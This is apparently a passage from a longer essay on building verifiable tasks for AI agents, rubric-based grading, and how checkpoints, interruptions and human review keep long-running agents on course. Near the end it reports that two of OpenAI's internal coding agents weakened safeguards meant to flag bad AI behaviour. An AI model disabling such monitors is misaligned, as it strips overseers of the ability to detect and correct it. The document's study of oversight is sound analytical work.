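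*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes WorkForge, a system that produces more tasks from the same amount of expert work. Experts describe how they do a type of job, including the sources they need, the decisions they make and what they deliver. An agent then collects real files that fit the description. The system records facts about the files and uses those facts to write a task, a hidden solution plan and a rubric. WorkForge produced 16,665 tasks in 40 fields, each with about 22 rubric criteria.

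In one task, an investment committee wants to know which well-known stock-market factors still earn extra returns, and in which regions. The agent must turn 297 data files into a presentation, a workbook and a cleaned dataset. Programs check 8 of the 23 criteria, including whether the agent gives the right starting date for the emerging-market data. A language model judges the other 15, such as whether the agent compared regions over the same period and treated -99.99 as a code for missing data. An agent that read this code as a return would conclude that investors had lost almost everything that month. Checking these criteria can catch careless analysis, but it can't show whether the recommended factors will keep earning extra returns.

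The paper tests the checks by training a model on each of three sets of 1,000 recorded runs, one chosen by the programs' scores, one by the language model's and one by the average of both. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, the resulting models scored 14.9, 15.6 and 22.1. This suggests that the two kinds of check catch different faults. The averaging is fairly lenient, however. A run needed an average of 0.7, so one that passed every program check could qualify with only 0.4 from the language model.

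GDPval tests models on work from many occupations. Training on the full collection raised the score of a base model, which had little previous training as an assistant, from 45.5 to 73.6, but raised the score of a model that already had such training only from 79.4 to 82.4. GLM 5.3, a more capable model, produced the recorded runs, so some of the improvement probably came from imitating it. The paper also acknowledges that experts did little to calibrate the checks.

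### Verifying a reference answer from sources

A third approach is to establish the right answer before anyone asks the question. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *VADE*, do this for finance, law, energy and medicine. (They are a different group from the one behind Prove2Me.) Their system works as follows:

1. An agent finds an analysis that public documents can support and ties each part of it to exact quotations.
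2. Another agent works out a reference answer, and a program checks the quotations and the arithmetic.
3. A third agent derives the answer again from the same quotations, without seeing the reference answer.
4. A fourth compares the two answers and traces any important difference to its cause.
5. Only then does an agent write the question, with a list of what a correct answer must contain and which errors make it fail.

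For example, the American bank SouthState increased its allowance for bad loans by 33% between December 2024 and June 2025. Chen and colleagues asked six models whether this showed that its loans had become riskier. The increase isn't evidence of riskier loans, because the bank's filings show that its total loans grew by 39% over the same period, so the allowance fell from 1.37% to 1.31% of loans. All six models reached this conclusion but still failed the task. Three attributed the increase to the bank's acquisitions, a cause the filings don't establish, and the others made mistakes such as misstating a figure. This is a very strict standard, and a client might have been happy with some of these answers.

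Two reviewers with finance backgrounds examined 186 of the finance tasks, and 174 (93.5%) needed no substantial correction. In 9 of the other 12, the scoring list included a requirement that wasn't in the question. One reviewer flagged 14 tasks and the other 5, with only 4 in common, so a third reviewer might well have found more problems.

VADE is itself an agent team, and it beat a single agent at the open-ended job of writing these tasks. When the same model wrote 50 tasks from the same documents in a single session, 16 had faulty reference answers, compared with 4 of the team's 50. But the team used a median of 24 million tokens per finished task and discarded about two-thirds of its candidates. A single agent with the same token budget might have closed much of the gap.

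The experiment also suggests that a reviewing agent should work out its own answer before reading another agent's. Chen and colleagues took 133 errors that the independent derivation had exposed and gave the faulty answers to two inspectors in turn, who could see both the answer and the evidence. The inspectors found 57% of the errors and missed 32% entirely. They often missed cases where the answer was consistent but the evidence supported another answer equally well. This comparison favours independent derivation, because it includes only errors that the method had already caught.

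The six models passed between 19.4% and 66.4% of the finance tasks. Training on successful attempts raised one smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 5 to 16 correct out of 75 new tasks. The model also improved from 29.6% to 51.9% on expert-written public questions from Finance Agent Benchmark v2. The second result is more convincing because it shows the model learned more than how to satisfy VADE's scoring lists.

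### Do the criteria cover what matters?

Chen and colleagues conclude that professional tasks can stay open-ended and still be verifiable on a large scale. Their grader's agreement with people supports this, as does Wei and colleagues' comparison on 120 desktop tasks:

| Work | Grader | Agreement on single criteria | Agreement on whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks | Programs | 97.3% | 94.2% |
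| Desktop tasks | Language model | 92.2% | 79.2% |
| Finance and law answers | Language models | 96.7% | 81.7% |

Language models and human reviewers agree less often on whole tasks than on single criteria because one disputed criterion can change the verdict. Human reviewers would have failed six of the 30 finance and law answers that the language models passed. On the desktop tasks, the language model relied on screenshots and missed small errors, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two.

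Rubrics also work fairly well for essays. *iRULER* (2026) found that a language model using a rubric agreed closely with two experienced graders, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A text-only version reached 0.76.

These figures show that automated graders can apply a list of criteria much as people do, but not that the list is complete. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that medical rubrics work best when a criterion directly addresses the fact an answer gets wrong, and often miss serious errors that no criterion mentions. For example, an answer could meet every criterion about diagnosis and follow-up and still recommend a dangerous dose. Clarifying the criteria doesn't necessarily help either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made language models agree more with each other but not with people.

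The best evidence that experts notice things their rubrics leave out comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to assess answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three levels of quality. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, their rankings closely matched the intended order, with a correlation of 0.908. Their rubric scores matched it much less well. But *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, points out that the weaker answers were worse in every respect. Real answers often differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics are good for detecting such differences.

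Comparing answers in pairs could help a team choose between several drafts, but it can't show whether the best draft is good enough to send to a client.

Sometimes there is no single expert standard to match. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that experts who scored business ideas with the same rubric still applied different assumptions and thresholds.

VADE avoids such disagreements by leaving out questions its sources can't settle. About 31% of the candidates that reached the stage of matching claims to quotations stopped there, and the system rejects ideas that could lead only to an unsupported prediction or causal claim. An investor would probably want to know whether SouthState has set aside enough money for bad loans, but an answer that says it has would fail the task. Excluding such judgements is reasonable for a test, but they are much of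 what clients pay analysts for.

### Who does the open-ended part?

Even a complete list of criteria may only move the difficult work to whoever writes it. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested whether models recognise the underlying issue in a professional problem. In one task, a manager wants an improvement plan for an underperforming employee. The important fact is that the employee is a protected whistleblower, but models wrote competent plans without taking this into account. They could explain the relevant ideas when asked directly, so a request that mentioned the issue would have been much easier, but whoever wrote that request would already have done the most important part of the work.

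The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, recognised the real problem in 27.9% of 223 tasks, though newer models may do better. Answers that missed the problem still met about half of the remaining criteria, so a plan that would get the company sued could receive a fairly good mark if the rubric left out the crucial criterion.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) provides similar evidence about grading. Graders were about as consistent with only the official answer (0.888, where 1 is perfect) as with the full rubric (0.880). Nearly all the rubric's value came from the official answer, which someone had already worked out. VADE's design also fits this objection, since its agents write the question last. When they wrote it first, 5 of 20 questions needed their requirements corrected, compared with 1 of 20 when they wrote it last. A client can't work in that order, because they start with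 a question and don't know the answer.

Even so, a person may not always have to do this part. VADE's agents wrote their own reference answers and scoring lists, and most of these survived expert review. Results are less encouraging in medicine, where *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models given no examples captured some of the general intent of physicians' rubrics but not the detailed clinical criteria.

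Writing criteria is also more worthwhile when people can reuse them often. A bank that analyses its loans every quarter can use a good rubric for years, but writing one for a single acquisition could take as long as assessing the deal.

A team of different models might recognise the real problem more often than a single model. In KWBench, at least one of the eight best models recognised it on 50.7% of tasks, nearly twice the rate of the best model alone. But identifying which models had recognised it required the hidden criteria.

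## How does human direction keep agents on course over time?

People who commission open-ended work often can't list everything they want in advance, but they can usually tell when a draft has gone wrong. They can check drafts while the agents are still working instead of waiting for a finished product.

### Goals, checkpoints and interruptions

Suppose a museum asks a team of agents to plan an exhibition about the history of its town. The curator can direct them in three ways:

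- **Setting the goal:** before the agents start, the curator tells them the budget, the floor space and the intended audience.
- **Inspecting at a checkpoint:** the agents stop once they have chosen the objects, and the curator approves the list or sends it back before they write any labels.
- **Interrupting:** the curator notices that the agents are planning a room around a painting the museum sold last year, and stops them.

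A temporal check stops the agents on schedule, even when nothing seems wrong. An interruption requires somebody to notice a problem while the agents are running, so it offers no protection overnight.

Agents can also stop to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude itself sorted the reasons, using 500,000 cases of each kind:

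| Why Claude Code stopped | Why users interrupted |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches (35%) | To supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information (21%) | It was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%) |
| To clarify a vague request (13%) | They had enough help to continue alone (7%) |
| To ask for passwords or access (12%) | To do the next step themselves (7%) |
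| To get approval for an action (11%) | To change the requirements (5%) |

In many of these exchanges, the person supplied something the agent didn't have, such as a preference, a password or a fact about the code. Adding more agents wouldn't have helped, as Heng's experiments with a hidden fact showed. People also keep setting the goal after work begins, because a request that seemed clear often turns out to allow several approaches. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so the number of questions doesn't measure their usefulness.

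### How much work one error can spoil

Checkpoints limit the damage from an error because later work often builds on the error. If the museum's agents plan around the missing painting for a week, they may waste a week's work, but a curator who inspects their work daily and spots the problem would limit the loss to a day's work at most.

In a team, other agents can build on one agent's error, so the limit on unsupervised work should depend on how much the whole team does between human inspections. Ten agents that each run for an hour can produce ten hours of work based on the same mistake. A limit in minutes also allows more work between inspections whenever a developer switches to a faster model.

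A simple calculation shows how much checkpoints can help. Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent makes an error on 1% of them, and a single error ruins the result. After every m steps, a reviewer inspects those steps, and if they find an error, the agent redoes them.

A stretch is free of errors with probability $0.99^m$, so the agent needs $1/0.99^m$ attempts at it on average. With a perfect reviewer, the whole task therefore takes

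$$\frac{100}{0.99^m}$$

steps on average. That is about 111 steps if the reviewer checks every 10, and 273 if they check once at the end. The reviewer who checks every 10 steps also has less to read, although they have to stop and look about 11 times instead of three.

Real reviewers miss things. If a reviewer catches a share c of the faulty stretches and never rejects a clean one, the chance that the final result is clean is

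$$\left(\frac{q}{q+(1-q)(1-c)}\right)^{100/m}, \quad \text{where } q = 0.99^m.$$

The fraction is the same one that describes a faulty mechanical check, applied once for each stretch. The last column below uses a reviewer who catches 80% of faulty stretches:

| Steps between checks | Total steps, perfect reviewer | Inspections, perfect reviewer | Inspected stretches that are clean | Clean final result, 80% reviewer |
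|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 111 | 11 | 90% | 81% |
| 20 | 122 | 6 | 82% | 80% |
| 50 | 165 | 3.3 | 61% | 78% |
| 100 | 273 | 2.7 | 37% | 74% |

Without any review, the result would be clean 37% of the time. A single review at the end doubles that to 74%, and checking every 10 steps raises it to 81%. Even checking every step raises it only to 82%, because the reviewer still misses a fifth of the errors. So in this example, frequent checks mainly save work, while reliability depends mostly on how good the reviewer is. To get a clean result 95% of the time while checking every 10 steps, the reviewer would have to catch about 95% of the faulty stretches.

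Frequent checking could also make the reviewer worse. With a check every 10 steps, nine stretches in ten are fine, so a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is usually right. The reviewer could easily get tired or bored and stop looking carefully. If that lowered the catch rate from 80% to about 71%, the final result would be no more reliable than with a single check at the end, though the agent would still take only about half as many steps (107 instead of 203).

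The effect could also go the other way, because 10 steps are easier to review properly than 100. The calculation leaves this out by using the same 80% for every length.

How often to check an agent's work also depends on what an inspection costs. Suppose each inspection has a fixed cost and the reviewer is perfect. If an inspection costs as much as one of the agent's steps, checking every 9 or 10 steps is cheapest. The best interval rises to about 27 steps if an inspection costs as much as 10 steps, and to about 62 if it costs as much as 100. The interval is therefore longer when an agent's work is cheaper relative to a person's time. It is also longer for better agents, reaching about 95 steps with an error rate of 0.1% and an inspection that costs as much as 10 steps.

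The calculation assumes that the agent might do better on another try. An agent that keeps making the same mistake, as o4-mini did in Checkers Jumping, could redo a stretch many times without success. The reviewer would then have to explain what was wrong or suggest another approach, which takes more understanding than spotting the fault.

Periodic inspection also assumes that the work can be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But a person has to inspect those actions before the agent takes them, even if someone checked its work recently.

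### Ten steps at a time

Developers of working systems often let agents take only a few steps before a person intervenes. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed development teams for 20 case studies. In 68% of deployed systems, agents ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and in 47% they ran for fewer than five.

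The 68% represents about 41 of 60 systems in production or pilot use, not a share of all 306 practitioners. With a sample that small, the true share could easily be 12 points higher or lower. Pan and colleagues also recruited many participants through their own professional networks.

Some of these systems may not need a limit. An agent that looks up a policy, drafts a reply and gives it to an employee finishes its job in a few steps. The survey counts steps before human intervention, which doesn't distinguish a short job from a long one with frequent checkpoints.

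The interviews help explain why agents run for so few steps. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers. Its agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each task, but not which task to do next.

Teams that deliberately limited how many steps their agents took gave three main reasons: complex problems, unpredictable agent plans, and the time users had to wait. The first two reasons suggest that the agents weren't good enough to be left alone. The third has more to do with convenience, although two-thirds of deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond.

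Pan and colleagues argue that organisations deliberately give up some capability to get more control over their agents. This motive is hard to separate from the agents' weakness, since people want more control over something that keeps making mistakes. But organisations could still want control if agents became more reliable. A hospital, for example, might want a clinician to answer for a treatment decision even if an agent made better decisions on average.

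Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely. That agent worked on a copy of the system, and its changes had to pass strict automatic tests before they could affect the real one. This fits the claim that agents can have more freedom when a program can check their work. In the insurance system, by contrast, people might not notice a mistake until somebody loses money or a patient has to wait for treatment.

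The study ran from April to November 2025, when teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. If the limits existed mostly because agents were weak, we would expect developers to have relaxed them since then.

### How long agents run unaided

Three sets of figures show how far agents can get without help. People often confuse them because all three involve lengths of time:

| Source | What the time refers to | Result |
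|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How long Claude Code actually ran before stopping | Median of 45 seconds, with one turn in 1,000 lasting over 45 minutes |
| METR | How long a person would need for tasks that an agent completes half the time | About a working week |
| OpenAI | How long a person would need for tasks that researchers gave to agents | Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help |

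Anthropic's figures on turn length show how much freedom people gave agents at the start of 2026. The median hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They then shortened slightly, possibly because many new users had joined. The increase was gradual and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that it happened partly because people were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work.

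Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it also has some evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes, so the figures don't show that staff got better results by intervening less.

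All of this concerns interactive sessions, where a person starts each turn. The teams that wrote a compiler or proved theorems ran for days, so agents can work for much longer than a 45-minute turn.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent can run for 10 hours.

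A 50% horizon is also a poor measure of reliability. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who knew which tasks were in which group could let it do the first group unsupervised and avoid assigning it the second.

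Measured horizons have grown very quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that the best figure rose from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates.

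The update also included a few tasks that take judgement. In one, models had to design a test of AI systems that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff marked the results. None was good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

Ordinary work is harder than these tests suggest. Faisal describes calculations by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published. At a success rate of 80%, the horizon for real work was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with roughly five and 11 hours in estimates based on METR's chart. Someone who needs an agent to succeed on 80% of everyday jobs should probably check on it much more often than the METR-based estimates suggest.

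EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, according to figures from OpenAI's own researchers, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase doesn't measure improvement in the models alone.

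The risk of leaving agents unattended varies a lot with the kind of work. If it were the same for every two-to-four-hour task, a researcher who left three running overnight would find all three done on about one morning in ten. But agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, and only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A sensible schedule would therefore leave much longer between checks on some jobs than on others, even at the same company.

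### Do people catch the mistakes?

Human direction probably helps agents succeed at longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. Some of those tasks might have succeeded anyway, so the figure doesn't show how much the interventions helped. The same uncertainty applies to the researchers' interventions in the Navier–Stokes project.

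A small experiment gives a less encouraging picture. As part of *TeamBench*, Kim and colleagues had people do some of the benchmark's tasks in 40 sessions. Some worked alone, some worked in teams of three, and some reviewed the work of two agents, one of which planned while the other carried out the plan. Afterwards, the researchers ran the same script that marks the agents' work:

| | One person alone | One person with two agents | Three people |
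|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Median time | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Median number of actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Work declared a pass | Not recorded | 16 | 11 |
| Work that passed every check | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average share of checks passed | 80% | 79% | 60% |

The people who reviewed agents mostly approved and submitted the work. Nine of the 17 were done in under three minutes. The reviewers declared a pass in 16 sessions, but the script confirmed only four of those passes.

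Four is a lower bound, because the researchers couldn't fully recreate the conditions for one of the tests. Much of the work was also close to passing. But taken at face value, the figures mean reviewers rejected at most one of 13 faulty submissions. In the 100-step example, even a check every 10 steps by a reviewer who catches errors at that rate would raise the chance of a clean result only from 37% to 39%.

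Fatigue can't explain approvals that came within three minutes of starting. The participants may have trusted the agents too much, or they may not have cared about the result, since nobody was going to use it. A person whose job depends on the work would probably check it more carefully.

People are too quick to approve other people's work as well as agents' work. In the teams of three, the human reviewers passed all 11 submissions, although none met every check. When asked what had affected the outcome, team members blamed time pressure in 17 of 32 responses but blamed missed verification in only four.

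The three arrangements can't be compared directly because participants chose their own tasks, the tasks differed between arrangements, and the teams of three got mostly hard ones. So the nearly equal scores for people alone and people with agents don't show that agents saved time without lowering quality, although that is possible.

Kim and colleagues call this a pilot. One of their rules for a larger study is to exclude reviews of under five minutes from comparisons of results, which would have removed more than half of these sessions. That would help show what careful reviewers can achieve, but it would also hide how often people review carelessly, which a company planning to rely on checkpoints needs to know.

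Experienced users seem to move away from approving every step. By default, Claude Code asks permission for each action. Anthropic reports that its users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so keeping that setting means approving many actions. About 20% of new users' sessions ran with all actions approved automatically, compared with over 40% among people who had used the tool 750 times.

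The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving individual actions to watching for trouble. That fits the data, but experienced users may also have been doing harder tasks, which need more correction. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes went unnoticed.

People were also less involved in complicated work. On the simplest tasks, 87% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's API had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving each action is harder when a task has hundreds of them, but an early error in such a task can also affect the most later steps.

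People who step in only when something looks wrong have to be able to notice the problem. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. Scheduled inspections of the work itself at least don't depend on warnings that the agents can disable.

### Will agents outrun their reviewers?

Some researchers think people should design agents to work alongside humans before trying to make them autonomous. Pan and colleagues argue that human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle, rather than only as a temporary limitation. People know things about their field that agents don't, and many jobs have no quick automatic check. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 74% of the teams that answered a question about evaluation relied on people to check results, compared with 42% that used fixed rules.

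Starting with frequent checkpoints also has a practical benefit, because each inspection gives a firm more evidence about where its agents fail. After a few hundred inspections, it can check less often where the agents have done well and keep checking the rest closely. A firm that starts with full autonomy may not learn about the same failures until customers report them.

The opposing view is that human checking is temporary, because agents will soon produce far more work than people can look at. This is already happening at OpenAI, which reports that by mid-August 2026 agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 working days of activity for every day worked by a person. If researchers tried to inspect all of it, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour of an agent's work, and no time for anything else. The median researcher's daily use of agents then rose from just over $600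 in August to $2,400 in October, at list prices.

People already cannot inspect everything the largest teams do. A person who spent one minute reviewing what each of the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents did in a single hour would need more than four working weeks.

OpenAI expects that as agents take over more of the research process, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and hold back progress. Careful review could become one of those bottlenecks. A firm would then be under pressure to skip it, especially if its competitors already had.

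Firms can save reviewers' time by having them check only some results. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a language model to rate its confidence in each result. Experts then inspect the doubtful results and a random sample of the others. This is a sensible compromise, but the sample is mainly useful for estimating how often the agents fail. If 10 results out of 1,000 are wrong and an expert inspects 50 at random, the expert will miss all the wrong ones about 60% of the time. Catching the errors outside the sample depends on whether the model gives low confidence ratings to wrong results.

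A mechanical check removes much of the problem of keeping agents on course, as Lean did for the Fermat proof. When work can be checked this way, agents can run for as long as their owners will pay, and the only reason to stop them is the risk of wasting money.

Working faster doesn't help agents when people have to judge the result. If agents write 100 exhibition plans a day instead of one, a curator still has to choose between them, and most of the extra plans will go unread. Anthropic concluded that its game-building swarms needed much more human direction. A checkpoint after the first hour might have exposed the games' basic faults.

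The three kinds of direction will therefore probably last for different lengths of time. Approving every action already seems to be disappearing, at least in programming. Anthropic advises governments not to require it, arguing that it would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. The company bases this advice on software, where people can run the code to see whether it works. It acknowledges that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it.

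Setting goals for agents takes much less time than inspecting all their work, and the time it takes doesn't have to grow with the number of agents. At OpenAI, people still choose the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote there between January and August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company says "humans are still central to AI development". Even the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to build by March 2028 is supposed to work under human supervision.

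Agents may also get better at designing METR's tests. If models go from "borderline" to clearly good enough, people will have less reason to inspect each design on the grounds that their own judgement is better. People would still have to decide what METR should test for, since that depends on what they want to know.
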